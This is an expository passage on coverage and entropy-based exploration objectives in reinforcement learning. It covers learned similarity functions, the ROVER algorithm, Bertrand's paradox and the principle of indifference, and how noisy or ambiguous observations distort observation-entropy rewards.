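A good similarity function is hard to write down, so it would be convenient to learn one. *Geometric Entropic Exploration* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a program can learn one by maximizing the objective itself.

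They first had to make H_k easier to optimize, because it contains an average inside a logarithm, which is hard to estimate from samples without bias. Their solution adds a second function g and maximizes

E log g(x) − E k(x, x′) g(x) + 1

For a given k, the best g is 1/p_k(x), and the expression then equals H_k. A trained g therefore also gives an estimate of how densely the data lie around each point.

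Guo and colleagues ran the test on a fixed distribution over a line from 0 to 30, with no agent. The distribution had a peak near 7.5 with 30% of the data and a peak near 22.5 with the other 70%. In one version, the similarity was fixed at e^(−2|x−x′|). In the other, a neural network f mapped each point to an embedding, and the similarity was e^(−‖f(x)−f(x′)‖), with f trained to maximize the same objective as g. They tried each version on continuous data and on discrete data with 30 evenly spaced points.

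| | Fixed similarity | Learned similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 separate points | Two peaks recovered | Two peaks recovered |
| Continuous data | Two peaks recovered | Flat line |

With continuous data and a learned similarity, the estimated distribution was uniform even though the data had two peaks. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the network's ability to flatten the data, much as the coordinate u = F(x) flattened the lopsided policy's distribution in the corridor.

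A short calculation shows why maximizing the objective leads there. Let a(x) be the factor by which f stretches the line around x. If similarity fades over short distances, p_k(x) is roughly 2p(x)/a(x), so

H_k ≈ h(p) + E log a(x) − log 2

The middle term is the extra term from the change-of-variables rule, and the network can now increase it directly. If the embedded line's total length is limited to L, the average of log a(x) is highest when the network stretches each region in proportion to its density, a(x) = L p(x). This makes p_k equal to 2/L everywhere, so the peaks disappear. With 30 separate points, the network can move the points so far apart that the similarity between any two of them vanishes. That leaves p_k(x) = p(x), which is why the discrete test succeeded.

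If an agent could learn its similarity function this way, it could raise its score by changing the measurement instead of its behaviour. The objective therefore needs some outside constraint on k. Guo and colleagues add a penalty on the distance between the embeddings of consecutive states:

Σₜ (δ^q + ‖f(xₜ) − f(xₜ₊₁)‖^q)^(1/q)

Here q is 4 and δ is a small offset. The entropy objective pushes embeddings apart while the penalty pulls those of consecutive states together, so states one step apart end up closest, followed by states two steps apart. Distance between embeddings therefore approximates temporal distance.

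They tested the penalty in a grid world of two rooms, where the agent saw images and had to find a reward. In a noisy version, one square of the image took one of 65,536 colours at random at every step. With the penalty, the agent learned equally well in both versions, and the embeddings reproduced the layout of the rooms. Without the penalty, the agent did no better than a random policy in the noisy version.

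The colours did harm because the network was learning what to measure. They varied far more than the agent's position, so the network could satisfy the objective by separating colours and ignoring places. A randomly flickering lamp, by contrast, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

The penalty prevents the collapse, but its settings still influence what the agent does. Guo and colleagues varied δ and the weight of the penalty to get embeddings at three resolutions. At the finest, the agent covered each room almost evenly. At the medium resolution, it favoured the edges of the rooms, because states in the middle resembled one another while opposite walls still counted as different. At the coarsest, the embeddings almost formed a line, and the agent had no incentive to leave a single path. Guo and colleagues regard this as useful because a coarse embedding makes a very large state space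 manageable. It also means that the designer's choice of δ and the penalty weight determines whether following one path counts as good coverage.

### Coverage as a short average vector

Pratticò and colleagues arrive at a related objective with an algorithm called ROVER. It represents each state by a feature vector φ(s) and takes the average of these vectors over the agent's visits, known as the mean embedding:

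μ = Σₛ d(s) φ(s)

The policy minimizes the squared length of this average. Two perpendicular vectors of length one, visited equally often, have an average with squared length one half, whereas two identical ones have an average with squared length one. A short average therefore indicates that the agent visits states with different features. Multiplying out the square gives

‖μ‖² = Σₛ Σₛ′ d(s) d(s′) k(s, s′), where k(s, s′) = ⟨φ(s), φ(s′)⟩

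and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The objective is thus the average similarity of two independently drawn visits.

If only identical states are similar, the double sum reduces to Σ d(s)², the probability that two random visits are to the same state. The negative logarithm of this probability is the Rényi entropy of order 2. Shannon entropy is the Rényi entropy of order 1, and higher orders give more weight to frequently visited states. For the agent that spends 97% of its time in one of four rooms, the order-2 entropy is 0.06 and the Shannon entropy is 0.17.

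In this simple case, ROVER matches a uniform target without having to name it. With N states, the squared distance between d and the uniform distribution is

Σ (d(s) − 1/N)² = Σ d(s)² − 1/N

and the agent cannot influence the 1/N. Pratticò and colleagues call the objective target-free for this reason. It still needs a similarity function, so with a learned φ the uniformity is again over representations.

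For general similarities, minus the logarithm of ROVER's objective is −log E k(x, x′), while Guo and colleagues use −E log E k(x, x′). The first is the order-2 member of Leinster and Cobbold's family and the second is the order-1 member. Gallego and colleagues cite a theorem by Leinster and Mark Meckes that, for a given similarity function, some distribution maximizes every order at once. The choice between the two objectives therefore matters less than the choice of k, although they can still disagree when the dynamics make that distribution unattainable.

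ROVER learns its features by training an encoder to predict the next state's representation from the current state and action. It then fits a linear model of the transitions and uses it to calculate the average feature vector of any candidate policy. Where the data are too sparse for a prediction, the model sends the agent to an artificial sink state with its own cost. Without the sink state, unknown regions would have zero cost, and in tests the policy swung back and forth between rooms.

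In grid worlds of roughly 100 states, ROVER visited every state in fewer steps than the comparison methods. New runs of its final policy covered the whole world in about a tenth of the steps the original exploration took. Several other methods also visited many states during training, but their final policies stayed in one region.

The team also tested ROVER in the maze where the agent steers a ball, with 250,000 training steps and nine runs per method. They divided the floor into cells and measured the share of cells visited in 50 trajectories.

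| Method | Cells visited, from images | Cells visited, from position and velocity |
|---|---|---|
| ROVER | 81% | 83% |
| Random actions | 76% | 76% |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy | 65% | 65% |
| State marginal matching | 25% | 60% |
| Prediction error (random network distillation) | 24% | 48% |
| Contrastive intrinsic control | 20% | 82% |
| Mixture of entropy-maximizing policies | 17% | 20% |

ROVER came first in both columns, but random actions came second with images and third with positions. ROVER beat random actions by five to seven percentage points, while the results of random actions had a standard deviation of 12 points. The maze is evidently easy to cover by chance, so the test provides little evidence about harder environments.

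The score also suits the similarity function, because both leave out velocity. ROVER omitted it from the similarity when the input was position and velocity, and the cells omit it too. With images, ROVER compared single frames using a random, untrained network. In both cases the program set the scale of similarity to the median distance in each batch of data. Multiplying every distance by ten then changes nothing, so this step removes the choice of overall units, but someone must still choose which features to include and how to weight them relative to each other.

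Pratticò and colleagues also tested whether even coverage makes better training data. They trained learning algorithms on the experience each method had collected in a row of five rooms, without allowing further exploration. Contrastive intrinsic control's data were more even, while ROVER's were denser near the start and along the corridors. A cautious learner, which prefers actions that are well represented in the data, reached a goal in the farthest room only with ROVER's data. A less cautious learner did better there on average with the more even data, though its results varied widely between runs. The more useful distribution therefore depended on the learner as well as the environment.

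### Reasons for a particular choice

When the similarity function or target is explicit, critics can object to specific choices in it. Someone who wants a robot to practise reaching around obstacles can challenge the preference for keeping the arm near the block, and someone who thinks the middle of a room matters can ask for a finer embedding. Researchers can also train with several similarity functions and report which behaviours persist across them, a test that is hard to set up when the choice is implicit in an encoder.

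The same theorems hold for a wide range of targets, weights and similarity functions, so they give no reason to prefer one option. Designers who had a reason based it on a purpose, such as avoiding damage or estimating transition probabilities, or on knowledge of how people perform similar tasks. Such reasons are scarce before anyone has specified a task, and Lee and colleagues then default to a uniform target. This is still a choice, because a target uniform in x and a target uniform in x² send the agent to different parts of the track.

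## What does Bertrand's paradox show about uniform coverage?

A designer who knows of no reason to favour any state will usually choose a uniform target. The same reasoning has a long history in the philosophy of probability, where it applies to beliefs instead of visits. The principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921, holds that if we know of no reason to favour one of several alternatives, we should consider them equally probable. Each of the six faces of a die, for example, gets a probability of 1/6. For a continuous quantity, it is less clear which alternatives should count as equal. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem in which three reasonable choices lead to three different probabilities.

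### Three answers for one chord

A chord is a straight line between two points on a circle. Bertrand's problem, in its usual form, is to find the probability that a chord drawn at random is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

In a circle of radius 1, a chord whose midpoint is a distance r from the centre has length 2√(1 − r²). The inscribed equilateral triangle has sides of length √3, so the chord is longer than a side when r is below 1/2. The probability of this depends on which quantity we assume is uniformly distributed.

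If the chord's direction at one of its endpoints is chosen uniformly, the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3. The triangle can be rotated so that one corner is at that endpoint. The chord can make any angle from 0 to 180 degrees with the tangent there, and the two sides that meet at the corner divide this range into three equal parts. Only chords in the middle part are longer than a side.

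If we are indifferent about the chord's distance r from the centre, every value of r between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The longer chords are those with r below 1/2, which is half the range, so the probability is 1/2. If we are indifferent about where in the circle the chord's midpoint lies, regions of equal area are equally likely to contain it. The midpoints of the longer chords fill an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

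The last two answers differ for the same reason the two engineers on the track disagreed. Spreading the midpoints evenly over the circle makes r² uniform instead of r. *Defusing Bertrand's paradox* (Gyenis and Rédei, 2015) interprets the paradox as a proof that a uniform probability need not stay uniform when the outcomes are relabelled.

### An agent that makes cubes

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a simpler version in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side below 1 cm is 1/2. A cube with a side below 1 cm has a face area below 1 cm² and a volume below 1 cm³. Face areas range up to 4 cm², so if all areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. Volumes range up to 8 cm³, so if all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8.

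Suppose an agent runs the factory, and its state is the size of the cube it is making. An agent that covers side lengths evenly spends half its time on cubes with a side below 1, while an agent that covers volumes evenly spends an eighth of its time on them. Each has the highest possible entropy in its own coordinate, but the agent that covers volumes is 0.43 nats below the maximum for side length, and the agent that covers side lengths is 0.90 nats below the maximum for volume.

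If an agent covers the logarithm of the side evenly, it also covers the logarithms of area and volume evenly. The logarithm of the volume, for example, is three times the logarithm of the side, and a constant factor does not affect evenness. But the sides start at zero, where the logarithm goes to minus infinity, and no uniform distribution exists on an infinite range. The designer therefore has to set a smallest cube. If its side is 0.1, the agent spends 77% of its time on cubes with a side below 1, and this rises to 87% if the smallest side is 0.01. A logarithmic scale thus replaces the choice between side and volume with the choice of a cut-off, which the designer also has to justify.

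### Is the question ambiguous?

Many mathematicians, including Bertrand, concluded that the chord problem is badly posed. Louis Marinoff developed this reply in 1994, arguing that Bertrand's question conflates several questions about different procedures for drawing a chord. He distinguished seven of them and allowed that there might be infinitely many. Once we know the procedure, the principle of indifference gives one consistent answer.

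In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), Shackel objects that this misses the purpose of the principle of indifference. The principle is supposed to turn ignorance into probabilities, and not knowing how someone will draw the chord is just more ignorance. Shackel quotes van Fraassen, who similarly argues that we no longer need the principle if the problem specifies which quantity is uniform.

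Shackel shows that being indifferent about the procedures too, and averaging their answers, only raises the same problem at a higher level. An average over infinitely many probability distributions requires a weight for each region in the space of distributions, and that space has no natural weighting either. Different weightings give different averages, and being indifferent about the weightings starts a regress.

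Shackel traces the trouble to the set of chords. A chord is a set of points in the plane, so a collection of chords has no length or area of its own. To measure it, we must first map each chord to a number or a point, then use the length or area of the result. An encoder provides such a map for an agent's states. The map can also send different chords to the same point. If we describe chords by their midpoints, every diameter maps to the centre of the circle, so together the diameters get probability zero even though they point in every direction. Shackel rejects the answer 1/4 for this reason. Excluding diameters from the question fixes this problem and leaves the answer at 1/4.

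Another proposal is to apply indifference only to the finest division of the possibilities. The philosopher of science Norton replies in *Problems for Probability* that often there is no finest division, or there are several that contradict one another. A simulated environment does have a finest division, given by the numbers its computer can store, but these numbers are denser near zero, so the division isn't neutral.

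### Does symmetry single out one answer?

Jaynes (1973) argued instead, in *The Well-Posed Problem*, that Bertrand's question has a single correct answer. He was reluctant to give up the principle of indifference because it had served physics well. James Clerk Maxwell had predicted the viscosity of gases by judging which arrangements of molecules were equally possible, and experiments confirmed the prediction. Jaynes proposed applying the principle to problems instead of events. If two problems differ only in a detail that the problem statement leaves unspecified, they are equivalent and must have the same solution.

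Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand's question doesn't specify the circle's size, its location, or the direction from which we look at it. Since the direction is irrelevant, the density of the chords' midpoints can depend only on their distance r from the centre.

To use the irrelevance of size, Jaynes drew a smaller circle around the same centre. Every straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one of radius R, and the chords should have the same distribution in both, apart from scale. It follows that

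Pr(midpoint within distance r) = (r/R)^q

for some positive constant q. Indifference about distance corresponds to q = 1, and indifference about the midpoint's position to q = 2. Indifference about directions at an endpoint does not fit the formula for any q, because if it holds for one circle, it fails for a smaller circle inside.

The requirement that the answer not depend on the circle's location determines q. If the circle is shifted by a distance b, a straw that crosses both the old and new circles makes a chord in each. If the first chord's midpoint is at distance r from the old centre, at an angle θ to the shift, the second's is at distance |r − b cos θ| from the new centre. The probability of a small bundle of such straws is then proportional to r^(q−1) when calculated for the old circle and to |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) when calculated for the new one. These agree for every bundle only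 if q = 1, which makes the answer 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws onto a circle five inches wide. In 128 successful tosses, the chord lengths closely matched the prediction. Jaynes attributed the match to the tosser's lack of skill. Any other distribution of straws would produce different results on neighbouring circles, and someone who might miss the circle cannot control the straws that precisely.

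Jaynes conceded that he did not know how to apply the method to every problem of this kind. One of his examples is a mixture of wine and water that is at least half wine. The probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 if we treat all possible shares of wine as equally likely, but 1/3 if we treat all possible ratios of water to wine as equally likely. He suspected that such a problem is so underspecified that no solution can satisfy all the resulting symmetries.

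Even for the chords, the symmetries do not determine a single answer, because what they require depends on how the chords are produced. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) derives all three of Bertrand's answers from indifference to direction, size and location. When we throw straws, shifting the circle leaves each line in place but changes the midpoint of its chord. Suppose we instead throw darts at the floor and let each dart mark the midpoint of a chord. The midpoint now stays in place when we shift the circle, and the chord changes. Indifference to location then requires the density of midpoints to be the same everywhere, so q is 2 and the answer is 1/4.

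Drory obtained an answer close to 1/3 by standing a pointed stick upright on the edge of a circle and letting it fall. In 700 attempts it fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of the resulting chords were longer than the triangle's side, a share of 0.339. This experiment supports 1/3 just as the broom straws supported 1/2. Drory concludes that symmetry helps us calculate a distribution once we have chosen a procedure, but cannot determine which procedure to choose. Shackel had already made the related objection that Jaynes, by tossing straws, answered a narrower question about random lines in the plane.

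### Symmetries of an environment

Jaynes's reply therefore needs a known symmetry and a known way of producing the cases. Some reinforcement-learning environments have such a symmetry. For example, a wheeled robot moves the same way anywhere on a large, flat floor. Only a uniform density per square metre stays the same under every shift, so the designer has a reason to measure position in metres instead of squared metres. Walls and obstacles weaken this argument, but it still gives the designer some basis for the choice.

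The rotational symmetry of a round arena gives a reason to treat all directions alike, but no reason to divide the time between the centre and the rim in one way rather than another. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that if indifference in Bertrand's problem requires only symmetry under rotation, it is consistent with every probability from 0 to 1.

Symmetry helps even less with the robot arm and the block. Turning the whole arm about its base leaves its shape and reach the same, but bending the elbow changes both, so a degree of bend at one elbow angle is not equivalent to a degree at another. No symmetry turns a change of posture into a movement of the block either, so symmetry cannot determine whether waving the arm or pushing the block covers more.

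The other half of Jaynes's argument, the tosser's lack of skill, applies even less to a trained agent. He admitted that a precise enough machine could toss straws to produce any distribution of chords. A coverage agent is meant to be that kind of machine. It learns to control which states it visits, and the objective determines how often it visits them, so the visit frequencies cannot show that the objective was the right one.

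### Maximum entropy with a fixed measure

Coverage objectives maximize entropy, as does the maximum-entropy principle, a rule of inference that Jaynes also championed. Under this principle, we should adopt the highest-entropy distribution consistent with what we know, which is uniform if we know nothing. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, find that the rule resolves the chord problem no better than the principle of indifference does and leads to a further paradox.

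The statistician Grünwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, shows exactly where the dependence on the representation enters. In his example, Mr X distinguishes three outcomes, 1, 2 and 3, and Mrs Y can tell only whether the outcome is 1 or not. Neither knows anything else. Mr X gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/3, and Mrs Y gives it 1/2. To make their assumptions visible, Grünwald writes the entropy relative to a measure M, which assigns each outcome a weight:

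H_M(P) = −Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / M(x)]

Mr X and Mrs Y have each implicitly given every outcome a weight of 1. If Mrs Y instead gives the merged outcome "2 or 3" a weight of 2, because it contains two of Mr X's outcomes, she also gets 1/3.

Grünwald's theorem generalizes this. If two people's weights are consistent with each other, and both descriptions can express everything they know, then maximum entropy gives them the same probability for every event that both can describe. He explains this with a gambler who keeps reinvesting the winnings from a lottery. Dividing the money among the tickets according to the maximum-entropy distribution guarantees the highest growth rate in the worst case, and M sets the odds. Changing the description changes which tickets are on sale, but the gambler's problem stays the same as long as the odds change to match.

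For coverage, M plays the same role as the reference density that let the two engineers agree. The theorem's second condition also matters, because a description must express the limits that the environment's dynamics place on what an agent can do. A representation that leaves out velocity may be unable to express those limits, in which case the agent may behave differently even if the weights are carried over correctly.

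Grünwald says that M can come from knowledge of the domain, such as the symmetry of a die. Without such knowledge, he suggests using a uniform measure over the quantities we have information about, and using the result only for questions whose answers those quantities determine. This makes the answers independent of the representation, but it requires some information. Mr X and Mrs Y have none, so the method doesn't determine the probability of outcome 1. Grünwald advises against using maximum entropy at all in such cases. A designer without a task can't follow that advice as easily, because the agent has to do something.

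### What a rule can infer without a representation

Halpern and Koller prove in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* that any rule that gives the same answer in every representation can infer very little. Maximum entropy's answer does depend on the representation, as their example of an object we know nothing about shows. If our vocabulary contains only the word "colourful", maximum entropy gives the object a probability of 1/2 of being colourful. If the vocabulary instead contains "red", "blue" and "green" as separate properties, any of which makes an object colourful, then seven of the eight possible combinations include a colour, and the probability becomes 7/8.

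Halpern and Koller call a rule representation independent if it reaches the same conclusions under every faithful translation. A translation is faithful if it preserves the logical relations between events and adds no information. From facts that are certain, such a rule can conclude that an event has probability 1 if the facts imply it and probability 0 if they exclude it. In all other cases, the strongest conclusion it can reach is that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

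Suppose that an object has at most one colour, and that the rule gives "colourful" some probability α strictly between 0 and 1. Translating "colourful" as "red" is faithful, so red must also have probability α, and the same holds for blue and green. But translating "colourful" as "red, blue or green" is faithful too, so the three colours together must have probability α. This is a contradiction, because their separate probabilities add up to 3α.

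The result is weaker when some of the starting information is probabilistic. Halpern and Koller claimed in 1995 that even then, representation independence and a minimal condition about irrelevant information together allow hardly any inferences beyond logical deduction. They later withdrew the claim because of counterexamples, including an odd but representation-independent rule that infers from "the probability is at least 1/4" that it is at least 1/3. However, they do prove that no representation-independent rule can assume by default that unrelated events are independent, which rules out most useful rules.

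The argument about colours also applies to an agent's time. Suppose a rule fixed the share of time an agent should spend moving a block, given only that moving it and leaving it alone are different outcomes. The rule would assign that same share to moving it left, to moving it right and to moving it away, and also to all three together, even though the combined share must be the sum of the three. So no rule can derive a coverage target from the list of outcomes alone. It must also use something else, such as symmetry, the dynamics or a purpose.

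Halpern and Koller propose requiring a rule to give the same answer only under translations that someone considers reasonable. Replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" might count as reasonable, but replacing "red" with "sparrow" would not. They show how to construct rules that meet this limited requirement and still assume independence by default. A designer could likewise list the changes that should make no difference, such as moving the camera slightly or repainting the table, and look for a coverage measure that they don't affect.

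### Beliefs and objectives

Someone who accepts the principle of indifference and knows only what Bertrand's question states would have to believe that the same probability is 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4, which is a contradiction. A coverage objective is an instruction, not a belief, so it can't be false. A factory owner can tell one machine to cover side lengths evenly and another to cover volumes evenly without contradiction. Marinoff's reply fails as a defence of the principle, but it is adequate for objectives because the designer can give the question an answer by specifying what should be uniform.

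Stating a choice does not justify it, though. If designers defend a uniform target by saying that every future task is equally likely, they are applying the principle of indifference to tasks, and the paradox applies to their argument. Suppose customers will later order cubes. Whether the agent should spend half its practice time or an eighth of it on cubes with a side below 1 depends on which sizes they will order. If the designers don't know this, they have no reason to prefer either fraction.

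The worst-case argument for pretraining avoids assigning probabilities to tasks, but it still needs a list of goals. If a designer divides the cubes into sixteen goals of equal width in side length, eight of them cover cubes with sides below 1, but only two do if the goals have equal width in volume instead. In practice, the designer could find out what customers tend to order, which would be a better guide than either division.

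The contradiction returns when someone treats coverage as a measure of something independent of the objective, such as how many options an agent has. Suppose one machine can make every cube with a side of up to 1, and another can make every cube with a side between 1.6 and 2.

| | Side lengths covered | Volumes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Machine for sides 0 to 1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine for sides 1.6 to 2 | 20% | 49% |

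The first machine covers more side lengths and the second covers more volumes, but they can't each have more options than the other. Concluding from the table that either machine has more options requires a reason why side length or volume is the right measure of options. As with the chords, having no reason to prefer another measure does not justify the choice.

Halpern and Koller illustrate the difference with two agents that have different sensors and have not yet observed anything. Both can talk about the distance to a certain tree, and it seems unreasonable for them to reach different conclusions about it merely because their sensors differ. Similarly, replacing the camera that films a robot can reasonably change what a coverage objective rewards, but it should not change how many options the robot has.

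Some comparisons hold under every measure. A machine that makes every cube with a side of up to 1.5 can make everything the first machine can and more, so it covers at least as much by side, volume or any other weighting. Axioms for ranking sets of options often start from cases like this. The two machines in the table have no cube in common, so this kind of comparison cannot rank them.

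## What does an agent cover when states are raw observations?

A designer with no reason to prefer one set of coordinates could have the agent cover its raw observations, such as camera images. The designer then doesn't have to pick features by hand, and the program keeps everything the sensors record. But the coverage score depends on the sensors' noise and blind spots, and on how the program measures the distance between two images.

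### Distances between images

The usual measure is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between matching pixels. Suppose a 64 by 64 greyscale image, with black as 0 and white as 1, shows a white object of 4 by 4 pixels on a black table. If the object moves to a position that doesn't overlap its old one, 16 pixels turn black and 16 others turn white, so the distance is √32, or about 5.7. If the object stays put and each of the 4,080 black pixels becomes 0.1 brighter, the distance is √(4,080 × 0.01), or about 6.4. A nearest-neighbour reward can therefore be higher for turning up the light slightly than for moving the object.

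Pixel distance is also a poor guide to how far the object has moved. Moving it one pixel gives a distance of 2.8, and moving it four pixels, its full width, gives 5.7. Pushing it farther, even across the whole table, still gives 5.7 because the old and new positions no longer overlap. Size has a larger effect, since an object twice as wide and twice as tall gives 11.3 once it no longer overlaps its old position.

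Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, found a similar problem in agents rewarded for surprise. A network predicts the next observation, and the agent's reward is the squared prediction error. In eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros., agents did badly when the network predicted raw pixels and better when it predicted encoded images. Prediction is hard in pixel space, and Burda and colleagues suspect that small irrelevant details may dominate the errors. They wanted a feature space that was stable during training, contained all the important information and was compact. Raw pixels are stable and complete, but they aren't compact because they also contain irrelevant information.

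### Screens that show noise

Suppose the camera also sees a screen that fills 16 by 16 pixels of the image and sets each to a random brightness at every step. Two frames of this noise are typically 6.5 apart, which is more than the distance for moving the object. The frames also practically never repeat. Even after a thousand of them, the closest earlier frame is still nearly 6 away, so an agent can keep collecting reward by standing still in front of the screen. The reward for moving the object fades once the agent has put it in each of its 3,721 possible positions a few times.

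Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors as a reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains it as a confusion between uncertainty that more experience would reduce and randomness that it would not. It also distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on. In a maze built for *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried the television and could watch white noise at any time. Watching earned the largest novelty rewards under both a standard method and a new one meant to resist noise, although the new one was less affected.

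Exact entropy has the same weakness as the nearest-neighbour estimate. Suppose an environment has 100 rooms that are easy to tell apart, and a screen in one of them shows one of 1,000 images at random at each step. There are 1,099 distinct observations. Observation entropy is highest when all of them are equally common, which requires the agent to spend 91% of its time in front of the screen. This agent's observation entropy is 7.0, compared with 4.7 for an agent that visits all the rooms equally often. But if the state is the room, the screen-watching agent's state entropy is only 0.7, out of a possible 4.6. Unlike a lamp that flickers the same way everywhere, the screen changes the ranking of policies, because the agent can choose how much of the noise to see.

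An agent distracted by noise may even score higher on coverage. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent that seeks novelty with one that trains to reach a goal, in a grid world with a noisy television in one room. When the noise counts as part of the state, there are 371 states, of which the novelty-seeking agent covered 91% and the goal-trained agent 36%. The novelty-seeking agent also spent two to four times as long in the room with the television, and its success rate fell slightly more when the television was added, by about 11% compared with 8%.

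Noise can distract an agent even when there are few distinct observations. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. The agent's first action commits it to either inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or playing with a display that responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows the display's rule, so playing reveals nothing new. There are only four possible observations, yet rewards for surprising observations always favour playing. So does a reward for rarely seen observations, if the agent has at least 64 steps. Observation entropy would also favour playing, because after an inspection the display stays off and nearly all observations are the same.

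### States that look alike

Sensors can also make different states look the same. Zamboni and colleagues give an extreme case in their analysis of maximum observation entropy, the objective of spreading observations as evenly as possible. If every state produces the same observation, observation entropy is zero whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal, including one that never moves.

Most sensors lie between this case and perfect vision. Let S be the agent's state at a random moment and X its observation. The chain rule gives the entropy of the pair in two ways:

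H(S) + H(X|S) = H(X) + H(S|X)

The term H(X|S) is noise: it measures how much the observation varies while the state stays the same. The term H(S|X) is blur: it measures how uncertain the state remains once the observation is known. Rearranging gives

H(S) = H(X) − H(X|S) + H(S|X)

Blur is never negative, so leaving it out gives the lower bound that Zamboni and colleagues prove:

H(S) ≥ H(X) − H(X|S)

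The right-hand side is the mutual information between state and observation, so an agent's state entropy is at least the information its observations carry about the state. The table applies the formula to an environment with 100 rooms.

| | Observation entropy | Noise | Blur | State entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rooms, agent stays in one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identical rooms, agent visits all equally | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
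| Screen in one room, agent mostly watches it | 7.0 | 6.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Screen in one room, agent visits all equally | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 4.6 |

When the rooms are identical, observation entropy is the same for an agent that goes everywhere and one that stays put. With the screen, it is higher for the agent that stays put. Subtracting the noise entropy corrects the ranking with the screen, but it does not separate the agents when the rooms are identical, because the bound then guarantees only that state entropy is at least zero.

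Observations can also fail to distinguish states when several agents each see only their own surroundings. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) discusses methods that reward each agent for the entropy of its own observations. Suppose two robots share a floor of 100 squares and each observes only the square it is on. If they always move in step, each can maximize its observation entropy while together they visit only 100 of about 10,000 combinations of positions. Rewarding the entropy of their joint observations would fix this in principle, but the number of combinations grows so fast with the number of agents that nearest-neighbour estimates of this entropy become inaccurate.

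Zamboni and colleagues also state an upper limit on how far state entropy can exceed observation entropy. The limit is the logarithm of the largest singular value of the observation matrix, which lists the probability of each observation in each state. The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. Their own extreme case shows that this limit is too low. When n states all look alike, the largest singular value is √n, so the limit is half of log n, but an agent that visits all the states equally often has a gap of log n. The proof omits a factor of 2 from the formula for order-2 Rényi entropy. With the factor restored, the order-2 entropy of the states can exceed observation entropy by at most twice the logarithm of the largest singular value.

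The lower bound is valid and suggests maximizing H(X) − H(X|S), but the agent cannot calculate the noise term, H(X|S), without knowing which states it visits. The team therefore used a different penalty that requires only the observation matrix. This penalty is larger for observations that many states could have produced. Its guarantee relies on the faulty bound, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb.

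They tested it in a grid world of 44 cells, with rooms joined by narrow corridors. The agent observed a cell drawn at random from around its true position. When the errors were small, maximizing observation entropy produced nearly as much state entropy as training on the true states. When the errors were large, observation entropy still rose during training, but state entropy stayed well below that of the agent trained on the true states, and the penalty did not help. In a third version, a pair of glasses in one corner made all later observations exact. The penalty then steered the agent towards reliable observations and brought its state entropy closer to that of the agent trained on the true states.

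### Estimating the hidden state

An agent with memory can do better than treat each observation separately. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino et al., 2024) gives the example of a rescue robot that has to cover unknown terrain to find an injured person. Turning its camera in every direction would produce varied images without covering any ground. The agent therefore maintains a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it with Bayes' rule after every action and observation. The program draws a state from the belief at each step and rewards the entropy of the states it draws.

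This objective rewards the agent for staying uncertain. If a robot avoids every landmark, its belief spreads over the whole map, and the states drawn from that belief are varied even if the robot has hardly moved. The team calls this hallucination and counters it by subtracting a multiple of the belief's entropy at each step, so the agent gains less from being uncertain.

One test environment was a grid of 36 squares in four identical rooms, where the agent observed only which room it was in. An agent that divides its time equally among the rooms has the highest possible observation entropy, 1.4. Its state entropy can be anywhere from 1.4, if it keeps to one square in each room, to 3.6, if it spends equal time in every square. Across the experiments, maximizing observation entropy worked worse as the observations became less informative, while the belief-based objective still performed well.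 Penalizing uncertain beliefs always gave faster learning or a better final result. It also made the method less sensitive to errors that the researchers deliberately added to the beliefs.

A belief assigns probabilities to a list of states, so someone has to specify that list. The main experiments also calculated beliefs from full knowledge of the environment's dynamics and sensors. *Probing in the Dark* (ICLR 2026) avoids both requirements with LatEnt, an algorithm that learns a summary of the agent's history sufficient to predict future observations and maximizes the entropy of that summary. Pure noise doesn't help predict future observations, so the summary need not retain it. In tests, LatEnt led to higher state entropy than existing methods and better performance on later tasks. An unsigned online summary of *Probing in the Dark* describes a robot arm with noisy readings of a puck's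 position. The arm moved away from the puck to collect noise when maximizing observation entropy, but handled the puck when using LatEnt. LatEnt needs no list of states, but it still relies on its network to learn how far apart two histories are.

Such an agent may need to learn how to gather information more than it needs higher state entropy. Xie, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Explore in POMDPs with Informational Rewards*, argue that this learning is often the biggest difficulty under partial observability. For example, checking the traffic before choosing a route adds little to the variety of places a driver visits, but it can make the rest of the journey much better. Fetching the glasses in the grid world is useful for the same reason.

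### When observation entropy is a fair proxy

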